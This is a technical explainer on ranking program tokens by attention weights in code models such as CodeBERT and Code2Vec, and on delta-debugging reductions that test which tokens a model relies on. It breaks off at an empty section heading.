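# Ranking program tokens by attention to shrink a model's input, and testing whether the ranking shows what the model relies on

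## Background: code models, attention and what it means to rely on a token

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns something about it, such as a name for a method, the position of a bug or a sentence of documentation. The short Java method below, which sets up a screen in an Android app, is a typical input.

```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
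    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) gave this method to a model called Code2Vec. The task was to infer the method's name from its body, so the `onCreate` inside the braces counts as evidence, while the one in the signature is the name to be predicted. Code2Vec returned `onCreate`, which raises the question of which tokens produced that answer.

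A programmer could justify the prediction `onCreate` in several ways. The call to `super.onCreate` suggests a method that overrides another of the same name, and `Bundle` and `setContentView` are familiar from Android code that builds a screen. Rabin and colleagues deleted characters from the program as long as the model's prediction stayed the same, and ended with `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. The model's probability for `onCreate` fell only from 1.0 to 0.79, even though `Bundle` and `setContentView` were gone. So the model did not need those Android names to make its prediction. This doesn't show whether it used them in the full program, which is harder to determine.

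### Self-attention

A token here is a lexical unit of code, such as a name, keyword, bracket or operator. The statement `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);` has seven tokens. Most of the models discussed below are Transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Self-attention is the step in which information passes from one token's vector to another's.

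In each layer, the model multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much passes between them, and the value is what passes. For an input of $n$ tokens:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

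Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing with that length. The first expression is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output $z_i$ is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the whole step is

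$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Every attention ranking is computed from the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. They form a square table in which row $i$ shows where token $i$ draws its information from. Each row sums to one, but column sums vary, so some tokens receive a lot of weight from the others and some hardly any.

A model produces many such tables because each layer has several heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original Transformer had six layers of eight heads in its encoder, the part that processes the input. An encoder with twelve layers of twelve heads produces 144 tables for every input, or about 5.8 million weights for a program of 200 tokens. Ranking the tokens requires a rule for combining these weights into one number per token.

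A large $\alpha_{ij}$ means that $v_j$ has a large weight in $z_i$, but this alone does not show that token $j$ affected the answer. The value vector $v_j$ may be close to zero. The layer also adds $z_i$ to the vector already at position $i$ and passes the sum through another small network. From the second layer on, the vector at position $j$ already mixes in information from other tokens.

### Where researchers read the weights

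The formula is the same everywhere in a Transformer, but the query can come from three different places, and the resulting rankings differ.

Attention between input tokens uses a query from every token in the program. A token counts as important if it receives a lot of attention weight from the other tokens. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks tokens this way, averaging the weights over all layers and heads.

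Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained a 125-million-parameter encoder of the same name on functions in six programming languages and their documentation. They put a special token, CLS, in front of each input and used its final vector to represent the whole sequence. For a yes-or-no question about the input, the final classifier receives only that vector. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LEANCODE*, concluded that for classification the attention weights in the CLS row, which come from the single CLS query, matter more than those between ordinary tokens. The argument is sound for the last layer, which is the one they used, but in earlier layers every row contributes to the vectors that CLS later draws on.

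Models that write text use attention from a decoder to the input. The decoder produces its output one token at a time, and at each step it applies a new query to the keys of the input. Each input token therefore has one weight for each output token, and Wang and colleagues kept the largest. In their example, a model describes a bubble-sort function, and when it produces the word "bubble", most of the weight is on the tokens of the method's signature.

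The average attention weights for Java differ considerably between CLS and decoder attention. Tokens in method signatures have more than eight times the CLS weight of tokens in return statements, the next category, but only about 1.2 times the decoder weight. Logging statements rank third of 21 statement types by CLS weight and seventh by decoder weight. The CLS figures come from a search task and the decoder figures from a summarization task, so some of the difference may be due to the task.

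Two older models have no weights between tokens at all. A parser can turn a program into a syntax tree, whose leaves are the names and values in the code and whose inner nodes are constructs such as loops and assignments. For Code2Vec, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, represented a method as the set of paths between pairs of leaves. In `x = 7;` the path runs from `x` up to the assignment and down to `7`. The network turns each path and its two end tokens into a vector $\tilde c_i$ and weights it by

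$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(\tilde c_i\cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde c_j\cdot a)}$$

where $a$ is a single learned vector, the same for every program. The weighted sum of the path vectors then predicts the name. For a method that checks whether a collection contains a given object, the heaviest path led from the field `elements` to the return value `true`, with a weight of 0.23. The next three had 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07, which leaves nearly half of the weight spread over other paths.

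The successor model, Code2Seq (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018), keeps the paths and adds a decoder that generates the name word by word, with new path weights for each word. To get a token ranking from either model, one must first convert path weights into token weights.

### Tasks, scores and models

Four tasks recur in the experiments. One is method-name prediction, in which the model takes a method's body and returns a name. Code2Vec selects a whole name from a fixed list, while Code2Seq builds one word by word, producing `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` as a sequence of five words. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that were predicted. The versions that Rabin and colleagues trained had F1 scores of 37.7 (Code2Vec) and 59.2 (Code2Seq) out of 100.

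Variable-misuse detection is the task of finding where a programmer has used the wrong variable, a common mistake. Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*, give the example of a programmer who copied a line containing `object_name` and forgot to change it to `subject_name` in the copy. The model returns two positions in the program, one for the wrong variable and one for any occurrence of the right one, or a special position that means "no bug". Its accuracy is the share of programs it gets right. A recurrent network in the experiments of Rabin and colleagues found both positions in 52% of cases. Researchers create most of the bugs in such datasets by swapping a wrong variable into working code.

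In code search the input is a description in plain language, and the model has to rank candidate functions by how well they fit. Feng and colleagues mixed each correct function with 999 wrong ones. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

where $Q$ is the set of queries and $\mathrm{rank}_i$ the place of the correct function for query $i$. CodeBERT scored 0.748 on Java. A model that put the right function first half the time and second the other half would score 0.75.

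Code summarization is the reverse task, in which a model takes a function and writes a sentence describing it. (In older work, Alon and colleagues used the same term for predicting method names.) The metric is BLEU-4, which counts how many runs of one to four words the output shares with a reference description and penalizes short outputs. On Java, Zhang and colleagues measured 18.95 out of 100 for CodeBERT and 20.46 for CodeT5. BLEU-4 rewards matching the reference's wording more than describing the code accurately. GPT-4o, a much larger model that was not trained on these references, scored only 10.59 in the LeanCode experiments.

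CodeT5, the other model that appears throughout, has both an encoder and a decoder. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained it to recognize the identifiers in code and to recover them when they are masked.

These models are small (Code2Seq has 37 million parameters), and most of the code experiments use models of this kind, from between 2018 and 2022. Newer studies often use the same ones. *LEANCODE* takes its attention scores from CodeBERT and CodeT5, and *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) still builds on the CodeT5 encoder, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. One reason is that researchers cannot always get a newer model's attention weights. GPT-4o's interface does not expose them, so *LEANCODE* could test GPT-4o only on programs already shortened with scores from CodeT5. The findings are mostly untested on the far larger models that write code in 2026.

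### Sufficient, necessary, relied on

Saying that tokens "matter" to a prediction can mean any of three things. Tokens are sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from them alone. They are necessary if removing them from the full input changes the prediction. The model relies on them if its output depends on them, which shows in how the output changes when someone deletes or replaces them.

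An invented model makes the difference plain. Suppose it receives the body of the `onCreate` method and follows three rules:

1. If the body contains a name beginning with `on`, return that name.
2. If it does not, but contains `setContentView`, return `onCreate`.
3. Otherwise return `init`.

Given the full body, the model answers `onCreate` by the first rule. The token `onCreate` is sufficient, since the model gives the same answer when that token is the only input. It is not necessary, because without it the second rule produces the same answer. The model still relies on the token, because replacing it with `onPause` changes the answer to `onPause`. An experimenter who only deleted tokens one at a time would miss this reliance.

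The token `setContentView` is sufficient too. But in the full program the model does not rely on it at all, since the first rule has already settled the answer, and deleting or renaming it makes no difference. Only the two tokens together are necessary: without both, the model returns `init`. (A token can also be necessary without being sufficient. If the second rule did not exist and the first also required the word `super`, then `super` would be one.)

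Suppose someone shrinks this body step by step and deletes `onCreate` early on. The model still gives the same answer, so the deletions continue until only `setContentView` remains, a token that played no part in the original prediction. The procedure has worked correctly, because it tests only whether the remaining token is sufficient for the answer.

Rabin and colleagues make a related point about a function that uses the variable `mtime` where it should use `name`. A programmer could explain the bug by pointing to a few tokens, but that does not make the rest of the function unnecessary. Their models, however, needed almost none of the rest. They also note that their method differs from the more common attribution methods, which look for the most informative part of an input without assuming that everything else can be removed.

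### Two reasons to shrink a program

Rabin and colleagues shrank programs to explain models' predictions. They searched one input at a time with delta debugging, an algorithm from software testing, and used the model to check each candidate. In method-name prediction, the search generated about 350 candidates per program and took 106 seconds on average with Code2Vec, which is a reasonable time for explaining a single prediction.

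Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation in a self-attention layer, which grows as $d^2n+n^2d$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the length of their vectors. At moderate lengths the first term dominates, so the saving is only proportional to the number of tokens removed. For example, cutting inputs from 200 tokens to 120 reduced CodeBERT's arithmetic by 40%. Running a search on every input would have defeated the purpose, since they estimated that the method of Rabin and colleagues would need more than 30,000 hours for their test data of a million functions. They instead removed low-ranked tokens without checking individual predictions, and judged the result by the average score over the test set.

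An attention ranking meant to explain a prediction can use the weights from the run that produced the prediction. One meant to save computation has to use scores from earlier inputs because, as Wang and colleagues point out in *LEANCODE*, the task is nearly finished by the time the model has computed the weights for the current input. A ranking that saves computation also need not show which tokens the model relies on. It is good enough if the model still gives good answers on the shortened programs, even if it reaches them from different tokens than it would have used in the full program.

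## Reducing a program while the prediction stays the same

Delta debugging, the search that shrank the `onCreate` method, was about twenty years old when Rabin and colleagues tried it on code models. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) developed it for bug reports. Users tend to report a crash with the whole file that caused it, and a developer then has to find the few lines that matter. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller describes a version of the Mozilla browser that crashed when printing an 896-line web page. The algorithm cut the page to one line in 57 tests, and a second run on that line's characters left only the tag `<SELECT>`.

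Delta debugging works on any input it can split into parts, provided it has a test it can run on any selection of those parts. For a bug report, the test is whether the program still crashes, and for a code model, it is whether the model still returns the same prediction.

### Delta debugging step by step

The algorithm keeps track of the current program and a number $n$, which starts at 2.

1. Split the current program into $n$ parts of about equal length.
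2. Test each part on its own. If one of them gives the original prediction, throw away everything else, set $n$ to 2 and go back to step 1.
3. If none does, test each complement, which is the current program without one of the parts. If a complement gives the original prediction, make it the current program, lower $n$ by one (but never below 2) and go back to step 1.
4. If no complement does either, double $n$, or set it to the number of tokens if doubling would exceed that, and go back to step 1. If every part is already a single token, stop.

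Lowering $n$ by one in step 3 keeps the parts the same size, so the search continues with the remaining parts instead of starting again from halves.

The snippet `i++; return items.size;` has eight tokens. A hypothetical model returns the name `countItems` whenever its input contains both `items` and `size`, and it accepts any sequence of tokens, valid code or not.

| Query | Input | Same prediction? | What follows |
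|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i ++ ; return` | no | |
| 2 | `items . size ;` | yes | keep this half, $n=2$ |
| 3 | `items .` | no | |
| 4 | `size ;` | no | each half is the other's complement, so $n=4$ |
| 5–8 | `items`, `.`, `size` and `;`, each alone | no | go on to the complements |
| 9 | `. size ;` | no | |
| 10 | `items size ;` | yes | delete `.`, $n=3$ |
| 11 | `items ;` | no | |
| 12 | `items size` | yes | delete `;`, $n=2$ |

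After query 12, the only inputs left to try are `items` alone and `size` alone. The model has already failed on each, so the search stops. Trying every selection of the eight tokens would have taken 254 queries. The search was short because both tokens that mattered were in the same half. Zeller traces a case in which the first, seventh and eighth of eight elements matter. Neither half passes the test in that case, so the algorithm has to delete small pieces from a large remainder and needs 19 tests.

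The result `items size` is 1-minimal, which means that deleting any single remaining token changes the prediction. With $M(p)$ for the model's prediction on program $p$, $p_o$ for the original program and $p_r$ for the reduced one, the two conditions are

$$M(p_r)=M(p_o)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(p_r\setminus\{t\})\neq M(p_o)\ \text{ for every token } t \text{ in } p_r$$

The second condition covers only single deletions, so deleting two tokens at once might still leave the prediction unchanged. For example, if the input has to be valid code, neither bracket of a pair can be deleted alone, but both together might be. A 1-minimal program is therefore not always the shortest one with the same prediction. Ruling out every combination of deletions would take $2^{|p_r|}-2$ tests, which is more than a million for a reduced program of 20 tokens.

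For an input of $n$ parts, the algorithm needs at most $n^2+3n$ tests. If a single part is responsible and every selection containing it passes the test, the limit falls to $2\log_2 n$. For a program of 76 tokens, the limits are 6,004 and 12 tests. Most of the work usually comes late in the search. When Zeller reduced a C program that crashed a compiler, the first two tests cut it from 755 characters to 188, and reaching the final 77 took another 731 tests.

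### The prediction as the test

SIVAND, the tool from Rabin and colleagues, only compares predictions, so unlike an attention ranking, it also works when the model's weights are unavailable.

The table shows the steps that Rabin and colleagues published from the character-by-character search on the `onCreate` method. The score is Code2Vec's probability for `onCreate`, which started at 1.0.

| Step | Change since the previous row | Score |
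|---|---|---|
| 4 | `@Override` and `public` gone; `savedInstanceState` now `savceState` in the signature and `snceState` in the body | 1.0 |
| 7 | argument of `setContentView` cut to `s` | 1.0 |
| 10 | `super` cut to `s`, `Bundle` to `Bu` | 0.99 |
| 13 | `setContentView` cut to `View` | 0.98 |
| 15 | `View` gone, leaving `(s)` | 0.62 |
| 18 | `(s)` gone, `void` cut to `id` | 0.46 |
| 27 | `id` cut to `d`, `Bu` to `u`, argument of the `onCreate` call to `e` | 0.86 |
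| 29 | that argument gone | 0.79 |

By step 13 the search had broken up almost every name that a programmer would connect with Android, and the score had fallen by 0.02. The largest drop came at step 15, when the search removed `View`, the last piece of `setContentView`. `View` evidently contributed to the score, even though the prediction did not depend on it. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the later drops came from the method's increasingly irregular form. But the score then rose from 0.46 to 0.86 while the search kept deleting, so the score does not simply measure how much evidence is left.

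At step 18 the model gave `onCreate` a probability below 0.5, but the candidate still passed because no other name scored higher. A test that also required a score above 0.9 would have rejected the candidates from step 15 on and probably ended with a longer program. Zeller found the same effect with crashes. When he required the reduced input to crash the program at the same place in its code, rather than anywhere, the reduced inputs were longer for three of the six Unix tools he tried.

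The final program, `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, also shows the limits of 1-minimality. The parameter `u ve` is left over from `Bundle savedInstanceState`. Deleting `u` alone would leave a parameter without a type, which is not valid Java. Deleting all of `u ve` would leave a valid method, and perhaps the same prediction, but requires removing four characters at once.

### How far the programs shrank

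For the main experiments, Rabin and colleagues took programs the models got right and reduced them token by token. They drew 1,000 Java methods, averaging 76 tokens, for both Code2Vec and Code2Seq. For variable misuse, they drew 2,000 Python functions, averaging 82 tokens, half with a bug and half without, and ran them on a recurrent network (RNN) and a Transformer. The Transformer found both positions in 66% of cases and the RNN in 52%, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021).

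| Model | Removable tokens deleted, average | Lowest and highest | Candidates tried | Candidates with the same prediction | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 62.39% | 15–98% | 351 | 34 | 106 |
| Code2Seq | 61.22% | 11–97% | 355 | 34 | 59 |
| RNN | 93.61% | 29–100% | 237 | 31 | 3.7 |
| Transformer | 89.43% | 20–100% | 241 | 30 | 3.0 |

The percentages in the first column refer only to the tokens that SIVAND was free to delete, and the rules differed between the tasks, so they don't show that the misuse models need less of their input than the naming models. In the misuse task, SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable, because the model answers by pointing at variables. The RNN's 93.61% therefore means that little was left besides the variable names, and in some functions nothing else was left. With the Transformer, somewhat more of the surrounding syntax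 remained, especially in long functions.

In the naming task SIVAND could delete variables too, but every candidate had to be valid Java, since Code2Vec and Code2Seq read programs as syntax trees. This rule was the main limit on the reduction. Of the 351 candidates in an average Code2Vec search, only 37 parsed, and only about three of those changed the prediction. The figures for Code2Seq are almost the same. The average reduction of 62% therefore reflects how many tokens one can delete from Java without breaking its grammar more than how many Code2Vec needs.

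Parsing also explains most of the difference in running time. For each naming candidate, SIVAND had to assemble the program, parse it and extract its paths before the model could predict. The misuse models took the tokens directly. Within each task, running time was roughly proportional to the number of tokens removed. The slowest Code2Vec reduction took almost 12 minutes on a server with one graphics card.

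The scores mostly stayed high throughout the reduction. Nearly all programs started at almost exactly 100%. For Code2Vec, Code2Seq and, to a lesser degree, the Transformer, the last version that kept the prediction still had a fairly high score, and one further deletion changed the prediction. The final score depended little on how much of the program had been removed, except with the RNN, whose scores were slightly lower on programs that barely shrank.

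Rabin and colleagues also reduced programs that the models got wrong, keeping the wrong prediction unchanged. They used about 500 methods for each naming model and 1,000 buggy functions for each misuse model, which had predicted the right replacement but the wrong location. Averaged over all models, programs shrank by 62.9% when the prediction was correct and by 64.8% when it was wrong. (These averages apparently count all tokens, not just the removable ones, since the four figures in the table average about 77%.) The two averages are so close that how far a program shrinks doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

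### Choosing the parts and the rules

Anyone running such a reduction has to choose the unit to delete. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) lists bytes, characters, lines, tokens and syntax tree nodes as possible units. Rabin and colleagues also ran SIVAND on single characters, which removed another 10–20% of the characters in a program. The search was slow because there were so many more possible deletions, so they limited it to about 500 methods.

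Deleting characters is also a different experiment from deleting tokens, because it can replace a token instead of removing it. When `super` becomes `s`, the model receives a new name in the same position. A search over tokens can only keep `super` or delete it.

Reducing a program by tree nodes rather than by characters can change which evidence remains. Code2Vec correctly named one method `main` and made the same prediction for both reduced versions. The tree-node reduction left `void f(String args) {}`, which points to the signature and the parameter name. The character reduction removed the name `args` but kept a call to `Main` in the body.

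Researchers may also want valid code for reasons unrelated to the model's input format. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used the same algorithm as Rabin and colleagues, at about the same time, to study models that flag security vulnerabilities. They gave their models only candidates that compiled and contained no new bugs, which let them run an ordinary bug checker on each reduced program to see whether the original vulnerability was still there. More than 85% of their samples could be shortened without changing the model's prediction. The models had originally caught well over 90% of the vulnerable programs, but the figure dropped to around 60% when a detection counted only if the reduced program still contained the vulnerability.

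### Deleting branches of the syntax tree

If nine out of ten candidates fail to parse, it makes sense to generate only candidates that parse. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaces delta debugging with Perses, a reducer that compiler testers use. Perses parses the program into a tree and tries deleting nodes that the grammar allows it to delete. Each deletion removes the node and everything below it, for example a whole `if` statement with its condition, brackets and body, and Perses keeps the deletion if the prediction stays the same. One deletion can make another possible, so Perses repeats the process until it can delete nothing more. The result is 1-tree-minimal, which means that deleting any single node would make the program invalid or change the prediction.

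The comparison covered Code2Vec and Code2Seq on 350 Java methods: 100 with very common names, 100 with rare names, 100 shorter than ten lines and 50 of around 100 lines.

| | SIVAND, by tokens | Sivand-Perses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that parse | about 10% | all |
| Tokens removed | baseline | 20% more on average; about 30% more in long methods, 5% more in those with rare names |
| Reduction steps | about 20; over 50 in long methods | about 5 |
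| Time for a long method | about 17 minutes | about 8 minutes |

On the other three groups, both tools took less than two minutes per method, and Sivand-Perses was about 30 seconds faster. These timings exclude loading the model. Delta debugging loads it once at the start, but this version of Sivand-Perses reloaded it at every step, so the speed-up for a user would have been smaller.

With the same models and test, the tree-based search produced shorter programs than delta debugging because it can remove matching brackets together. Delta debugging had left in tokens that the models did not need for their predictions. The additional reduction supports the earlier point about the parser.

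Software-testing researchers have continued to improve the search. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *WDD*, observed that delta debugging on a syntax tree splits a list of nodes into parts with equal numbers of nodes, although one node may be a short declaration and the next a long function. In one compiler bug, the parts ranged from 5 to 8,752 tokens. Splitting by size cut the running time of an older tree-based reducer by 51%, but that of Perses by only 7%, and made the results from Perses only 1% smaller. *AutoDiDact* (2026) infers the parts and their nesting from the input, without a grammar. Zhou and colleagues tested on C and XML files that trigger bugs, and *AutoDiDact* is also designed for failing inputs, not for the predictions of code models. The same reducers should work on code models, since only the test differs, but splitting by size would probably improve Perses only slightly.

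### Reducing prompts

In 2026 several groups applied delta debugging to the prompts of large language models. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find the fragment of a harmless request that makes a model refuse. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) reduced a worked example that teaches a model to translate programming requests into logical formulas. They tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, hundreds of times the size of the code models above.

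A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single query is not a reliable test. Alfageeh and colleagues accepted a shortened example only if, on two runs, the model's formulas for two test requests matched those it had produced with the full example. If the formulas didn't match on both runs, they recorded the result as unresolved and the search did not keep the deletion.

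On average, the models still gave the same formulas after 65.3% of the example's characters were removed. The figure ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. All twelve runs, two for each model, started from the same 1,749-character example, so the average reflects differences between models and is weak evidence about prompts in general. Some unstable results also did not show up in the second run. Over ten new runs with the model's randomness setting at zero, four of the six models matched the original formulas every time. At the higher setting, only three did.

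The shortened examples often worked on other models too. At the zero setting, 22 of the 30 pairings of one model's example with another model produced usable output, which matched the target 78% of the time on average. The shortest example, 29 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B, matched only about 49% of the time on other models. A reduction keeps enough of the input for the model used to test it, but another model may need some of the deleted tokens.

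Coding agents choose among packages of instructions called skills by reading a description of each, and long descriptions cost money on every request. To shorten them, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillReducer*, split the descriptions into clauses, each expressing one idea, and ran delta debugging on the clauses. For every sample request, a language model still had to pick the right skill from a pool with four similar skills and one written to be confusing. Delta debugging and some rephrasing together shortened the descriptions by 48% on average.

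Gao and colleagues then installed the shortened descriptions in a real agent, Claude Code, and repeated the requests. Of 600 skills, 252 still worked. Another 245 worked only after they restored deleted clauses, and 39 worked only with the original description. The remaining 64 did not work even with the original. The simulated choice was fast enough to run thousands of times, but it was easier than the real one, and the search had deleted clauses that the real agent needed.

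## Turning attention weights into one score per token

CodeBERT produces 144 tables of attention weights for every input, and a ranking needs one number per token. Take four tokens from a return statement, and suppose that a single query gives them these weights in two heads:

| | `return` | `(` | `name` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
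| Mean | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Someone who can keep only two tokens would keep `name` and `(` using either the mean or the maximum, but `name` and `return` using head 2 alone.

### Layers, heads and queries

Let $\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weight that the query of token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. For DietCode, their pruning method, Zhang and colleagues average the weights that a token receives over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads. With $n$ tokens supplying the queries, this gives

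$$s_j=\frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Each row of weights sums to one, so the average score in a program of $n$ tokens is $1/n$. This doesn't affect the ranking within a program, but tokens in longer programs get lower scores on average, which matters when averaging scores across programs.

For LeanCode, Wang and colleagues use only the last layer, because they consider its weights the most accurate picture of how tokens relate in context. For classification they take the CLS row. For text generation they take the largest weight that the token receives at any of the $T$ output steps, with $\beta_{tj}$ for the weight from the decoder's query at step $t$:

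$$s_j=\alpha^{(L)}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_j=\max_{1\le t\le T}\beta_{tj}$$

Their printed formulas have no index for heads and leave out the softmax. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking for a single query, because the softmax preserves order, but it can change the ranking when scores are summed over several queries.

*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023) compared the attention of two bug-repairing models with that of human developers, and averaged each token's weights over the output steps instead of taking the maximum. The two methods can rank tokens differently. Suppose a model writes ten words, and one input token has a weight of 0.5 for one word and 0.01 for the other nine, while another has 0.1 for all ten. The first token ranks higher by the maximum (0.5 to 0.1) but lower by the mean (0.059 to 0.1). The maximum also tends to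 rise with the length of the output, since every extra word is another chance of a high weight.

One of the two repair models, Recoder, is a Transformer. Huber and colleagues took its scores from the first layer, the opposite of LeanCode's choice, because later layers increasingly mix information from different parts of the input. For the other model, a recurrent network called SequenceR, they used the decoder's attention weights. SequenceR had 67.1% of its attention on the buggy line and Recoder 12.7%, although both models were given its location. The correlation between their scores was only 0.27. Because the models differ in design and their scores come from different kinds of attention, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the models themselves.

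The choice of heads can matter as much as the choice of layer. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024), Anand, Verma and colleagues looked for heads whose weights follow the structure of the code. In layer 9 of CodeBERT, the head with the highest precision mostly attended from each token to the next one. A head that did only this would give every token except the first about the same total, so it would contribute almost nothing to a ranking. A plain average still counts it as much as any other head. (One can also learn a separate weight for each head.)

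### From word pieces and tree paths to program tokens

CodeBERT often splits a name into several pieces, each with its own attention weights. In the example function that Zhang and colleagues use, `printStackTrace` appears as three tokens. To get one score for a whole word $w$ with pieces $P(w)$, both Anand and colleagues and Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, take the average:

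$$s_w=\frac{1}{|P(w)|}\sum_{p\in P(w)}s_p$$

If the three pieces had weights of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.01, the name would score 0.03, their average. Adding the weights would give 0.09 and favor long names, and taking the maximum would give 0.06.

Recoder reads a syntax tree, so its attention falls on nodes, some of which cover several tokens. Huber and colleagues divide a node's weight equally among the tokens below it. If $a_v$ is the weight of node $v$ and $T(v)$ is the set of tokens it covers, then

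$$s_t=\sum_{v:\,t\in T(v)}\frac{a_v}{|T(v)|}$$

In their example, the node for `a + b` has a weight of 15, and `a`, `+` and `b` get 5 each. If `a` also has a weight of its own, the rule adds that weight to the 5. The rule gives scores to operators and brackets that have no node of their own, but it cannot show which token under a node attracted the attention.

Code2Vec and Code2Seq weight paths between two leaves of the tree. Rabin and colleagues went through the paths from the heaviest down and collected the nodes on them until they had $k$ distinct ones. This amounts to giving each token the weight of the heaviest path it lies on:

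$$s_t=\max_{p\,\ni\,t}\alpha_p$$

If each token takes the weight of the heaviest path it lies on, `elements` and `true` would both score 0.23 in the method that checks whether a collection contains an object, because both lie on its heaviest path. A token on all of the three next-heaviest paths would score 0.14. Summing the path weights instead would give that token 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.30 and rank it first. Summing favors tokens that occur on many paths, even if none of those paths is heavy.

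### One input, a whole corpus or one type of statement

All these formulas score a token in one particular program. A pruning method that wants scores in advance has to average over earlier programs. Let $s_j(d)$ be the score of the token at position $j$ in program $d$. DietCode uses the average over all $n_t$ occurrences of a token $t$ in a corpus, and LeanCode the average over its $n_t^c$ occurrences in statements of one type $c$, such as return statements:

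$$\mu_t=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{d}\sum_{j:\,d_j=t}s_j(d)\qquad\qquad \mu_t^c=\frac{1}{n_t^c}\sum_{d}\sum_{\substack{j:\,d_j=t\\ \mathrm{type}(j)=c}}s_j(d)$$

Zhang and colleagues computed their averages from more than 100,000 Java functions. Among tokens that occurred at least 50 times, `boolean` scored highest, at 0.0294, and `coverage` lowest, at 0.0000543. Modifiers such as `public` and `private` scored high, while `if` and `switch` scored low.

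They also scored whole statements, using a weighted average meant to reduce the influence of unimportant tokens:

$$a(S)=\sum_{t\in S}w(t)\,a(t),\qquad w(t)=\frac{\exp(a(t))}{\sum_{u\in S}\exp(a(u))}$$

The scores are so small that the weighted average is practically a plain average. The largest possible difference between two tokens' scores is about 0.029, and $e^{0.029}$ is 1.03, so the highest-scoring token in a statement gets at most 3% more weight than the lowest-scoring one. Method signatures scored highest at 0.00411 and `case` statements lowest at 0.00232.

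Wang and colleagues object that averaging a token's score over a corpus isn't meaningful, because the score depends too much on where the token occurs. In CodeBERT, the scores varied most for words such as `accumulate`, `pure` and `commerce`, and least for numbers, separators and brackets. The same word scored high in a method signature, in a function call or as a returned variable, and low in a condition. The table shows CLS scores for five of the study's 21 statement types, based on about 909,000 functions in a code-search dataset.

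| Statement type | Average score, whole corpus | Average score, within type | Variance, whole corpus | Variance, within type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method signature | 0.337 | 1.745 | 1.56 | 6.70 |
| Return | 0.278 | 0.202 | 1.33 | 0.177 |
| If condition | 0.248 | 0.083 | 1.21 | 0.048 |
| Continue | 0.253 | 0.046 | 1.35 | 0.0016 |
| Case | 0.238 | 0.040 | 1.15 | 0.0067 |

The corpus averages are nearly the same for every type of statement, because the same tokens appear in all of them. They are about a fifth of the within-type average for tokens in signatures, and about six times the within-type average for tokens in `case` statements. This is good evidence against using one score per token for the whole corpus.

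The variance falls partly because scores in `if` conditions and `case` statements are small, and small numbers have small variances. The standard deviation falls only from about 4.4 to 2.6 times the average score in `if` conditions, and from 3.7 to 1.5 times in signatures. So even within one type of statement, a token's score in a particular program can be far from its average. Knowing the statement type helps even less for decoder scores, whose variance falls only from 17.6 to 16.0 in return statements and rises from 18.2 to 30.9 in signatures.

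A score computed on the input itself would avoid this problem, but it requires running the model on the full program, which pruning is meant to avoid. The averages take less computation. Wang and colleagues collected the scores during the last of eight training epochs, which lengthened that epoch from 37.5 to 53 minutes and the total training time by about 5%. At prediction time, scoring a token only requires a table lookup. But every `name` in a return statement gets the same score, and a token that never occurred in the training data has none.

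### The length of the value vector

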